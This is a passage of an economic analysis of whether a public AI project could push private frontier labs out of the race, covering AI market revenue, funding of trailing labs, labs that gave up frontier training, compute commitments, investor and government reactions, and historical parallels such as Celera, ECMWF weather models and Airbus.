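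A cheap rival can gain share while the established labs keep growing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that open models took a larger share of OpenRouter after DeepSeek released R1. Over the same period, use of the top US labs' closed models rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. If the market grew more slowly, a cheap rival's gains would be more likely to reduce the labs' revenue. Growth may already be slowing, since Ramp's customers spent only 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens in October than in September, and 0.5% more on Anthropic's.

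### Why customers don't always buy the best

For many tasks, customers would not pay more for a better model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) gives routine coding, summarisation, data extraction and customer service as examples of work that companies can hand to cheaper systems. Such work may become a larger part of the market. Customer service rose from 0.8% of Ramp's classified AI spending in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects customer service departments to prefer fast, inexpensive models.

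Large bills also make customers look harder at price. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had already used up its 2026 AI budget, according to Ramp's report in the spring. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

The evidence is less clear on how much extra business a lower price would bring. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that a model priced 10% lower has only about 0.5–0.7% more usage. But it compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which could hide much of the effect of price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10%. If that applied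 to a public project, halving its price would roughly double its usage and leave its revenue about the same.

Existing customers rarely switch providers. In mid-2025, 11% of teams told Menlo Ventures that they had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, BigDATAwire reported. In the a16z survey, many of OpenAI's customers kept using older models because they still "work well enough". But Menlo estimates that business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026, so more than four-fifths of it went to purchases that nobody was making a year earlier. A newcomer could take much of a market growing that fast without persuading anyone to switch.

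Google can reach customers through products they already use. Moore notes that Google moved existing subscribers onto its AI plan, which raised its count of paying AI customers without their having to choose Gemini.

Some customers also want control over the model and their data. Fortune (2026) reports that open-weight models are easier to adapt and give companies more assurance that nobody will use their data to train a competing product. A public project could offer the same assurance, as well as local data centres, but some companies may be just as reluctant to give their data to a government.

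### How a public project might sell its model

Selling at cost wouldn't make a public model the cheapest choice. Its price might be well below the $0.70 that closed models cost, but its closest competitors would be Kimi and DeepSeek, which already sell for a fraction of that. A free public chatbot would have even less of a price advantage, because most consumers already use a private one for free.

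Government purchasing could be a more reliable source of users, since ministries, schools and hospitals may value local data storage or guaranteed access above a higher score. A government could also exclude some competitors. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work, and a similar rule elsewhere would remove a public model's cheapest rivals from that part of the market. Neither step would win over the small group of technology and finance companies that provide most of the private labs' business revenue. For that, the public model would probably need to match Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at coding.

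A project could also build an excellent model and have almost no users, particularly if it only published the parameters. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that most people can't use published parameters unless somebody also supplies the chips, further training and a convenient interface. The paper compares monthly downloads in May 2025 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models: 6 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and 29,000 for the openly developed OLMo 2-7B.

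Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company can download a model once and serve it to a million people. Usage figures for government-backed models such as Switzerland's Apertus are hard to find, so these non-profit models are the closest available comparison. Their figures suggest that publishing a model isn't enough to attract many users.

### How much second place earns

A lab close behind the leader can still earn very large revenue. According to You and Bye, Anthropic more than tripled its annualised revenue in the first quarter of 2026, to above $27 billion, while its models trailed the leader's. Labs further behind earned far less.

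| Developer | Position | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | About two months behind | Over $27 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Tied for first | $50 billion ($70 billion by Anthropic's accounting) |
| xAI, late 2025 | Briefly first that summer, then overtaken | Under $1 billion |
| Mistral and the dedicated Chinese labs, late 2025 | Mostly several months behind | Under $1 billion each |
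| All open-weight developers together, September 2026 | Mostly three to eight months behind | At most about $7 billion from businesses |

The last row applies Menlo's 4% to all $177 billion of business spending on AI. Much of that spending pays for applications, and the companies that host open models keep part of the money, so the models' developers probably earn much less than the row shows.

The steep drop suggests that a lab might lose most of its income by falling from two months behind the frontier to six or eight. But Chinese and open-weight developers also earn little because they give their models away, charge low prices, and face distrust from American customers. An American lab eight months behind would keep its sales staff, cloud partners and existing contracts, so it could probably earn much more than those developers do.

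Revenue also overstates how much a second-place lab can spend on its next model, because serving customers is expensive. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months. Even without $72.4 billion of non-cash charges, Anthropic lost more than $8 billion. According to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company expects $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, to fall due by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year, well above its annualized revenue of $81 billion. Anthropic therefore needs more growth or more outside money, even while it shares first place.

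The exit rule counts only income that depends on continued frontier training. Anthropic would probably lose most of its sales fairly quickly if it stopped training frontier models, since its customers tend to move to each new model. OpenAI might keep more of its revenue for a while, because many of its customers are content with older versions. Anthropic therefore has a stronger reason to continue frontier training.

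All these figures come from a market that no public project has led. They can't show how customers would respond if a government led for a year, or how much the private labs would then earn. If a public leader sold its model cheaply to everyone, including the coding companies that spend the most, private labs could lose income much faster than they have from competing with one another.

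## Funding records of labs that fell behind

A lab with commitments as large as Anthropic's might need outside money to keep training while a public project led. Investors have so far given trailing labs plenty of money. The start-ups that gave up frontier training mostly did so in 2024, when they had little revenue, and they cited cost more often than falling behind.

### Labs that kept raising money

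Anthropic was once a trailing lab. In May 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead, investors valued the company at nearly $5 billion. That September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, according to Fortune (2023), and Google had already invested $300 million. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than 190 times the 2023 figure, Fortune (2026) reported. Early investors' returns were a smaller multiple because each new round diluted their shares, but anyone who had refused to back the second-best lab would still have missed a very large profit.

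Other labs have found money while behind, or before they had released anything:

| Lab | Position | Money | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Probably more than four months behind | €3 billion, September 2026 | Samsung, Scaleup Europe Fund, PSG Equity |
| xAI, inside SpaceX | Briefly first in 2025, then overtaken | $16.4 billion of capital spending in one quarter of 2026 | SpaceX's shareholders and revenue |
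| Meta | About two months behind in April 2026 | More than $100 billion | Advertising profits and some debt |
| Z.ai | About six months behind in June 2026 | About $560 million, January 2026 | Hong Kong stock market |
| MiniMax | Several months behind | About $620 million, January 2026 | Hong Kong stock market |
| Safe Superintelligence | No released model | $3 billion, 2024–25 | Venture funds |
| Thinking Machines Lab | No product when funded | $2 billion, July 2025 | Venture funds |

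The best open-weight models, usually Chinese, trailed the frontier by about four months in early 2026, and Mistral's were probably further back. Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) reports that the round nearly doubled the company's valuation to more than €21 billion. Luxembourg joined as a new investor, and France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, also took part. Mistral argues in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that customers used to ask who could build the most powerful model, and now ask how to use AI without giving up control of it. For investors who worry about dependence on American suppliers, a growing American lead may be a reason to invest more.

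Yet €3 billion isn't enough to compete at the frontier, even if it can keep a trailing lab in business. SpaceX's AI business spends roughly that much on buildings and equipment every three weeks.

SpaceX's AI business includes xAI, which Elon Musk merged into SpaceX in February 2026. The business's revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) attributes the growth to computing leases, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, and xAI's model, Grok. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for its lease, according to inter.capital, an investor's website. At that rate it would supply about half of the AI business's revenue, so Anthropic is helping to fund xAI even though xAI is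 a competitor that has fallen behind it.

Leicht took these leases as a sign that xAI saw no business in being second-best, but the company has kept releasing models. In July it offered Grok 4.5 at prices far below Anthropic's and OpenAI's (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*). A day later Musk conceded that nobody had released a model as good as Anthropic's (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). By August he was calling Grok 4.6 "objectively #1" (Terzo, 2026, *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6*). Investors may well be less convinced than he is. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that the spending will need customers outside the technology sector.

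Meta can fund its AI spending from a profitable advertising business, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't make him stop spending. A Fortune headline from October described the spending as his attempt to own everything after years of building on Apple's terms. He would still have that motive if a public project took the lead, unless he trusted a government more than he trusts Apple.

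Investors back Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab for a different reason: they are betting on well-known researchers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever's backers are also betting on a research route that other labs may have missed. A public project that took the lead using today's methods would barely change these bets.

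Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares while they were losing several times their revenue, and Z.ai told investors that most of the proceeds would go into model research. Its earlier backers included investment funds owned by Chinese cities. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so being six months behind them is less of a disadvantage there. If a public project took the lead but served only its member countries, the labs behind it would likewise face less competition elsewhere.

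### Labs that gave up or cut back

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. In March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training computation. Twelve days later Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. Inflection announced it would now adapt models for business customers. Later that year its new chief executive, Sean White, said it had stopped competing to build next-generation models. The company's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but earned very little.

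Adept, which was building AI that could operate ordinary software, raised $350 million in 2023. Amazon hired its chief executive and much of his team in June 2024. Adept said in its announcement that continuing to develop general models would have required too much attention to fundraising. Investors had not necessarily refused to fund it further.

Character.AI had millions of users for its chatbot characters when Google hired its founders that August, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The company said it would make more use of the many pretrained models now available from others and focus its own work on post-training and products. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become insanely expensive.

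The German company Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million of funding in late 2023, but much of that was research money and orders, and equity made up a smaller part. In September 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model wasn't enough of a business. The company turned to software that helps governments and firms use AI models, including those of other developers.

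Kai-Fu Lee's Beijing company 01.AI stopped training its largest models around the end of 2024 and moved some of its staff to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Lee argued that only big technology companies could afford to keep training such models. 01.AI later built business products on DeepSeek's free models. This is the closest case to a lab cutting back because a leader gives its model away, but the decision came before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have caused it.

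Apple could have afforded to keep developing its models on its own. In January 2026, it and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. Apple said its evaluation had found Google's technology the most capable foundation. Apple had never been a frontier lab and still does some of its own model work, so it cut back rather than exited. It is the only company in this section that openly gave a rival's quality as its reason for cutting back. Because Apple makes most of its money from phones, a model it buys can serve it almost as well as one it trains.

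### What separates the two groups

The size of the lag doesn't clearly separate them. Inflection was about a year behind GPT-4 when it stopped, longer than the lags in the table above, but by its own tests it was close to GPT-4 in quality. Adept and Character.AI hardly competed on general benchmarks. A sovereignty argument isn't enough either, since Aleph Alpha and Mistral made much the same argument to similar European backers.

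Access to money from outside the model business seems to matter more. Meta has advertising, xAI has SpaceX, and Z.ai had backing from city funds with an interest in supporting local industry. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI depended on investors who would have had to pay several times more for each new generation of models. Mistral fits this pattern less well, although it had customers such as Airbus and HSBC by the time it raised its latest round, and its backers included Samsung and the chip-equipment maker ASML.

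Timing may matter as much as any of this, since all the start-ups stopped within about ten months of one another, before business spending on AI took off. Investors in early 2024 had not yet seen a trailing lab earn billions of dollars, as Anthropic has since done. If a public leader took most of that revenue, the conditions of 2024 might return.

Inflection's investors also reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in, and Character.AI's did much better. If Microsoft, Google or Amazon will pay for the researchers anyway, a venture fund can afford to back a lab that may lose. A public project would weaken this protection if it led the big companies to lose interest in frontier AI, but it could restore the protection by paying well to hire the researchers itself.

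Half a dozen retreats are too few to support a general rule, and the record is probably biased towards survivors, because companies announce funding rounds but rarely announce that they failed to raise money. Some labs may have quietly replaced their own base models with open-weight ones, and some founders never raised enough to start. The reasons companies give for retreating may also be unreliable, because a start-up whose founders have just left has an incentive to describe a defeat as a change of strategy.

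### The claim that nobody would catch up

In April 2023 Anthropic was trying to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Future Timeline's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023). The company wanted to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, as Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* also records. In its pitch deck for investors, quoted by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

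TechCrunch obtained the documents, and its reporting is the source for the wording. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) repeated the main figures and referred to "AI self-teaching". The phrase suggests how Anthropic thought a lead could become permanent, with models helping to train their successors.

The forecast concerns models that come after 2026, so nobody can fully test it yet. But the leaders of 2025 have so far not extended their leads. Anthropic, which never ranked first on Epoch AI's index that year, had caught up with OpenAI by October 2026. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, reached first place in 2025.

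Anthropic's prediction has held up better if it meant that only newcomers would be shut out. Apart from xAI, every company that led between April 2025 and April 2026 was already a major AI developer when Anthropic wrote the deck, and xAI had one of the richest founders in the world. But promising to keep pace with OpenAI while shutting out companies that didn't exist yet would be an odd way to ask investors for $5 billion.

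Anthropic makes a similar argument in the prospectus (S-1) it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and reports the company's warning that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. The measured speedups described earlier probably don't yet outweigh diffusion, so investors can price in the possibility of a runaway lead, but they can't yet observe one.

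Even insiders have been poor at predicting who can no longer win. In September 2025, Musk said that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", according to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026). He withdrew the claim ten months later. Investors who remember this would want strong evidence before accepting a government's claim that its lead was permanent.

Even if investors accepted such a claim, it might increase spending before reducing it. If they believed that whoever led in 2029 could never be caught, they would invest the most in 2027 and 2028, while the outcome was still open, and stop only once the public project had won. Anthropic used a similar argument to raise money when it was behind, and rivals of a public project could do the same.

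### Commitments that make stopping costly

A lab that has promised to buy computing for years would still have to pay for some of it if it gave up training. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The paper argues that the labs can't slow down because capital has already been built or priced on speed.

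Anthropic's prospectus gives more recent figures. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), the company has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz and Parekh both put the total at about $800 billion. Anthropic owes much of the cloud money whether or not it uses the computing. As of June, its customers had promised only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, and many of them can leave with little or no notice.

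In the exit rule, C should include only the cost a lab avoids by stopping. In the earlier example with a $20 billion generation and a $500 billion prize, a lab with no second-place income quits when its chance of winning is below 4%. If $15 billion of the cost is for computing it must pay for anyway, stopping saves only $5 billion, and the threshold falls to 1%. If it can rent out the unused chips at half price, stopping saves $12.5 billion, and the threshold is 2.5%.

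Commitments therefore keep a lab in the race only if it has no better use for the chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it moved all of its research computing to serving customers, it would have about five times as much capacity to sell. That would help in a growing market, but hardly at all if a public project were selling a better model at cost.

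Renting out chips works for xAI because Anthropic and others want them. If a leading public project discouraged several labs at once, they would all have chips to rent out and the price would fall. The project could prevent this by taking over their leases. It would gain computing power it needed anyway, and the labs would lose one of their main reasons to continue.

The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind. The SpaceX deal runs until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, and Amazon in return agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $20 billion of it subject to milestones. Amazon gets part of that investment back as sales, so it has a reason to support Anthropic even in second place while it needs a customer for its data centres. It would have less reason to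 do so if a public project would rent the same space.

Rosenbacke and colleagues are probably right that these contracts make a voluntary slowdown harder. But the contracts can also force a losing lab to stop altogether, because a company that owes about $108 billion a year may run out of money when sales fall, while one with few fixed costs can shrink.

That wouldn't happen quickly. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, although its accounts showed a loss. The cash would cover more than a year of its commitments even with no revenue. A public project that took the lead tomorrow would face a rival whose investors had already paid for its next few models.

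### How each kind of investor might react

Venture investors make their money from a few enormous successes, so they will back a lab with a small chance of winning if the returns would be large enough. A public project would hurt them more by credibly promising to sell at cost for ten years than by having a better model, because the promise would reduce what a private lab's comeback was worth. They would also ask whether the state might seize a lab that came back. Money already invested would stay in the lab, so their doubts would show only when it next tried to raise more.

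Public shareholders can sell on any day, but their sales don't take money out of the company. They mainly make it more expensive to raise funds by issuing new shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most institutions will own all the big AI companies, much as an index fund does, which would keep some money flowing to the laggards. Anthropic's founders also hold a special class of shares that, according to Mowshowitz, lets them largely run the company indefinitely, so shareholders who wanted to end its frontier training would probably have to persuade the founders.

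So far, markets have reacted only mildly to a lab losing its lead. Anthropic's sales grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers weak by the company's own standards and compared with OpenAI. He links the slowdown partly to complaints about Anthropic's models. The company's value implied by prediction markets fell by only about 4%, though he thinks traders already knew of its troubles. A state that sold AI at cost might frighten investors much more, as politicians frightened shareholders in Celera, the company that raced the public genome project.

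Regulation may worry shareholders less than one would expect. Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November 2026, the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for significant federal rules. One day's trading is weak evidence, since the price may have risen for another reason. But shareholders didn't treat the proposal as a disaster, and some may expect rules to burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

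Parent companies have the most money to keep training models, and they can also stop with the least damage. Google or Meta could fund a trailing lab for years from advertising revenue. Either could also put another company's model into its products, as Apple did. A public project that offered reliable access on good terms might persuade a parent to give up training where it couldn't persuade a start-up, because the parent would still have a business afterwards. Meta would be less likely to accept such an offer because it wants to own its technology.

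Lenders have the least reason to wait for a lab to come back, because they earn interest if it survives and little extra if it wins. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, warns that even the largest technology companies now borrow for data centres they used to finance from profits. He adds that smaller firms borrow against chips and expected lease payments. If a public project took the lead and threatened those payments, lenders could stop lending while shareholders were still hopeful.

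States may react in the opposite way to lenders. Luxembourg invested in Mistral in September 2026 and helped launch the European Future AI Initiative in December, so it was backing both a private lab and a public one. France has done the same through Bpifrance. If a foreign public project took the lead, governments would probably give more money to their own trailing labs, for the same reason Mistral gives its customers. Even if the leading project were its own, a government might hesitate to ruin a company it partly owns.

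### Government stakes and rescues

The United States has been moving towards owning part of its AI companies without taking them over. In June 2026 President Trump favoured a partnership between the public and the AI companies, an idea close to one from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs but said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake.

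According to Rao (2026), Anthropic has instead pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund. Amodei has also said the government and the public need "a stake" in AI, in remarks posted by Rupar (2026). But he went on to talk about regulation, so he probably meant a say in decisions more than a shareholding.

Owning shares in a private lab would complicate a government's public AI project. At the May valuation, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $48 billion. A government that held such a stake and sold its own model at cost would reduce the value of its shares, giving its finance ministry a reason to object. Investors might reasonably conclude that the project would never undercut the labs' prices by much, and keep funding the labs.

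Expected rescues would have a similar effect. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for data-centre debt, then said the company wasn't seeking one. The People United's campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* still cites the remark as proof that the industry wants a rescue. The subject came up again in autumn 2026 after a scandal at Nvidia. By Schiff's figures, the sector lost $500 billion in value in the scandal's first six days. Schiff suspects that investors are taking risks because they expect another bailout like the one in 2008, and he wants Congress to rule one out.

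In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project asks Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare for bailout demands before a crash. Investors may doubt a promise to refuse bailouts, because a government facing a collapse would fear losing jobs and its country's best AI labs.

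A successful public project would remove part of that fear. If the state already had the best model, it could let a private lab fail, hire its researchers and rent its data centres, and the country would keep its frontier AI. Lenders who understood this would have less reason to count on a rescue and might withdraw earlier. The fear for jobs and pension funds would remain, and it grows as the labs build more data centres on credit.

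Governments can also support private labs by hiring them, as the US-China Commission and MacAskill propose. A large state contract gives a lab income even if it falls behind, and investors may find that income safer than sales to customers who can leave at any time. Only labs without a contract would have to ask their investors to wait longer for returns.

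## Past public projects that faced private rivals

Governments have competed with companies in expensive technologies before, and each time investors had to decide whether to keep funding the companies. Five cases are especially relevant to AI: the human genome, weather forecasting, airliners (Airbus), the Space Shuttle and international satellites (Intelsat). They aren't a random sample, since Airbus and Intelsat, for instance, are included because people who want a public AI project have taken them as models.

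### The human genome and Celera

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort to sequence all human DNA, began in 1990 and aimed to finish in 2005. In May 1998, Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to finish the sequence in three years. The public project moved its deadline up to 2003, added an earlier rough draft and, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, asked for more money. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that many observers credit Celera with this acceleration. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera's sequencing effort ended there, and the public project finished in April 2003.

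Neither side had a clear technical lead in 2001. Celera broke DNA into millions of small fragments and had computers reassemble them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that free public maps and sequences greatly enriched such private data. In terms of the follower equation, diffusion ran mostly one way, because Celera could use whatever the public laboratories released and restrict the use of its own results.

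The public laboratories had agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to post new sequences online within a day. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, found that some centres were still releasing data only every three months in 1997, the same interval Venter later proposed for Celera. Germany had also promised its drug companies early access to data from its national programme. It dropped this arrangement for its sequencing centres by 1998, after American officials warned that such restrictions would exclude Germany from the project. An international AI project that published its work could have the same argument with members who wanted a head start for their own firms.

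Celera found customers despite the free competition, so rich customers may be willing to pay a lot for a small, temporary lead. Williams reports that drug companies paid $5–15 million a year for its database, while universities and non-profit institutes paid $7,500–15,000 per laboratory. Both groups paid even though the public project was known to be about two years from releasing the same genes. Venter said the drug companies "didn't want to wait for it." Celera's lead was also narrow, because only about 6% of the genes known today were in its 2001 draft and not yet in the public data.

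Most researchers had less reason to pay for Celera's data. Genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 averaged 1.2 publications each by 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Part of the difference arose because public laboratories had targeted medically important genes first. After allowing for this, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

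Some large companies preferred free data too. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the drug company Merck paid for a free public index of gene fragments in the mid-1990s because it feared that other firms' patents would obstruct its research. A bank or drug company might back a public AI model for a similar reason.

Investors were enthusiastic about Celera at first. In February 2000 the company had planned to raise $300 million but raised $855 million, Osborne reported in the trade publication BioWorld. The next month, news leaked that talks with the public project had faltered over Celera's wish to keep commercial rights. Bill Clinton and Tony Blair then called for scientists everywhere to have free access to raw genome data, and Celera's shares fell sharply.

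Applera's *Form 10-K* (2002), the annual report of Celera's parent company, records the retreat that followed. Celera bought a drug-discovery company in November 2001, Venter resigned as president in January 2002, and a sister company took over marketing the database in April. In June Celera cut 132 jobs, or 16% of its workforce, mainly in sequencing, data management, sales and administration, according to LabMedica's *Celera to Focus on Drug Discovery* (2002). By September, the shares held by outside investors were worth $638 million, less than Celera had raised in that one offering, though technology shares in general had collapsed.

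Celera turned to drugs before the public project had finished the genome, so a public technical lead can't explain this change of business. The public project's free release of its data is a better explanation. It hadn't yet taken Celera's customers, and the company's backlog of orders rose 23% in the year to June 2002, to $81.5 million. But it had removed the prospect of selling the same data for long. Celera's research cost $132.7 million that year, and drugs seemed to offer much more than data did. Analysts had already expected drug revenue to overtake database revenue quickly if the company succeeded, according to Los Angeles Times' *Celera Shares Soar on Genome Prospects*.

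Free release probably helped end Celera's database business by reducing its future value (V in the exit rule), while drug discovery gave Celera a better use for its money. The database lasted until 2005, when Celera stopped selling subscriptions and gave the data to a public archive. According to Agres in *Dueling Databases*, Celera had by then earned hundreds of millions of dollars from data. Williams mentions a quicker alternative, in which the government would have paid Celera to release its gene data immediately.

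### Weather forecasting and Google

In weather forecasting, companies overtook a public leader by training models on its archive. European governments founded the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in 1975, and for decades it generally produced the world's best forecasts for several days ahead. Its main model, HRES, uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), it forecasts the whole globe on a 9-kilometre grid up to ten days ahead. The centre also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, to show how uncertain the outlook is.

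ECMWF had also published ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a modern model. Google DeepMind used it to train GraphCast, which learns weather patterns from the record instead of calculating the physics. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one, and completes a ten-day forecast this way in less than a minute. *GraphCast* (2022), published in Science in 2023, reports that the model significantly outperformed the best operational system of its kind on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as temperature at a given height a given number of days ahead.

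That score made GraphCast look somewhat more useful than it was. A model trained to minimise its average error tends to blur storms whose position is uncertain, and blurred forecasts score well on the usual measures. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in Nature in December 2024, largely solved this problem by producing an ensemble of distinct forecasts. It beat the centre's own ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures and took about eight minutes to produce a 15-day forecast. Huawei and Nvidia had also trained weather models on ERA5, so the centre faced several new competitors at once.

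ECMWF responded by building an AI model. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that, like GraphCast, uses a graph neural network, which is suited to data from connected points. The researchers trained it on ERA5 and the centre's more recent records. It became fully operational on 25 February 2025, about 26 months after the GraphCast paper first appeared (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). An ensemble version followed in July. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts the AI system's energy efficiency at about 1,000 times that of conventional forecasting. The centre has since been extending the system to the ocean surface (*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, 2026).

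The private models helped other public forecasters too, because Google had released GraphCast's code and parameters. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) adapted the model to Canadian data, and the American weather agency NOAA produced a version that starts from the agency's own estimate of the current weather.

ECMWF lost its clear capability lead but kept its main users. *Beyond Resolution* still calls its physics-based system the operational backbone of European forecasting several days ahead. National weather services already relied on the centre, which supports its forecasts around the clock. Google's models also depended on public agencies to describe current weather using data from satellites, balloons and ground stations. Nobody left the field, and Google had little reason to leave because it earns its money elsewhere.

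The centre's long experience with physics-based models gave it little protection once a cheaper method worked. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. A public AI project could lose its lead in the same way if a private lab found a better training method, especially if the project had published the data the lab needed. But openness wasn't clearly a mistake for ECMWF, which exists to provide good forecasts and learned from its rivals how to make better and cheaper ones. A project that needed its lead to pause safely would have lost much more.

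### Airbus and the American aircraft makers

Airbus, the public competitor in the airliner market, began far behind its private rivals. When European firms formed it in 1970 to build the A300, a wide-body airliner, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed dominated the market for large jets. France's state-owned Aérospatiale and West Germany's Deutsche Airbus came to hold 37.9% each of Airbus, British Aerospace held 20%, and Spain's largely state-owned CASA held 4.2%.

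The governments supported Airbus mainly through launch aid, a loan towards the cost of developing a new aircraft. Airbus repaid it through a charge on each plane sold, so taxpayers bore much of the loss if a model sold badly. In terms of the exit rule, launch aid lowered the cost of the next generation and protected Airbus against failure. A private company in Airbus's position would have needed investors willing to wait decades for a return.

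Airbus had 18% of the market in 1993, more than 20 years after it began, and 57% a decade later. From 2015 to 2024, Airbus delivered 7,043 aircraft and Boeing delivered 5,312, so Airbus accounted for 57% of their combined deliveries. Part of its recent advantage came from Boeing's failures, including two fatal crashes that led regulators to ground the 737 MAX in 2019.

Airbus needed more than subsidies to win those customers. The A320, which entered service in 1988, introduced digital flight controls to ordinary airliners, and similar cockpits across Airbus's range made it cheaper for airlines to retrain pilots. The company also had an exceptional salesman in John Leahy, who ran its commercial side from 1994. But Airbus's aircraft were never so much better overall that they made Boeing's obsolete, and Boeing had almost the entire market for the very largest airliners until Airbus introduced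 the A380 in 2007.

Two of the three American manufacturers did leave, though Airbus was only part of the reason. Lockheed decided in 1981 to stop making its only large airliner, the TriStar. The plane's main problem was competition from McDonnell Douglas's very similar DC-10 in a market too small for both. The TriStar had also been delayed by the bankruptcy of Rolls-Royce, which made its engines. Airbus then took sales from McDonnell Douglas, which had invested too little in new designs, and Boeing absorbed the company in 1997. Boeing, the strongest private competitor, therefore got the factories and engineers of a weaker one, much as Anthropic got the use of xAI's chips.

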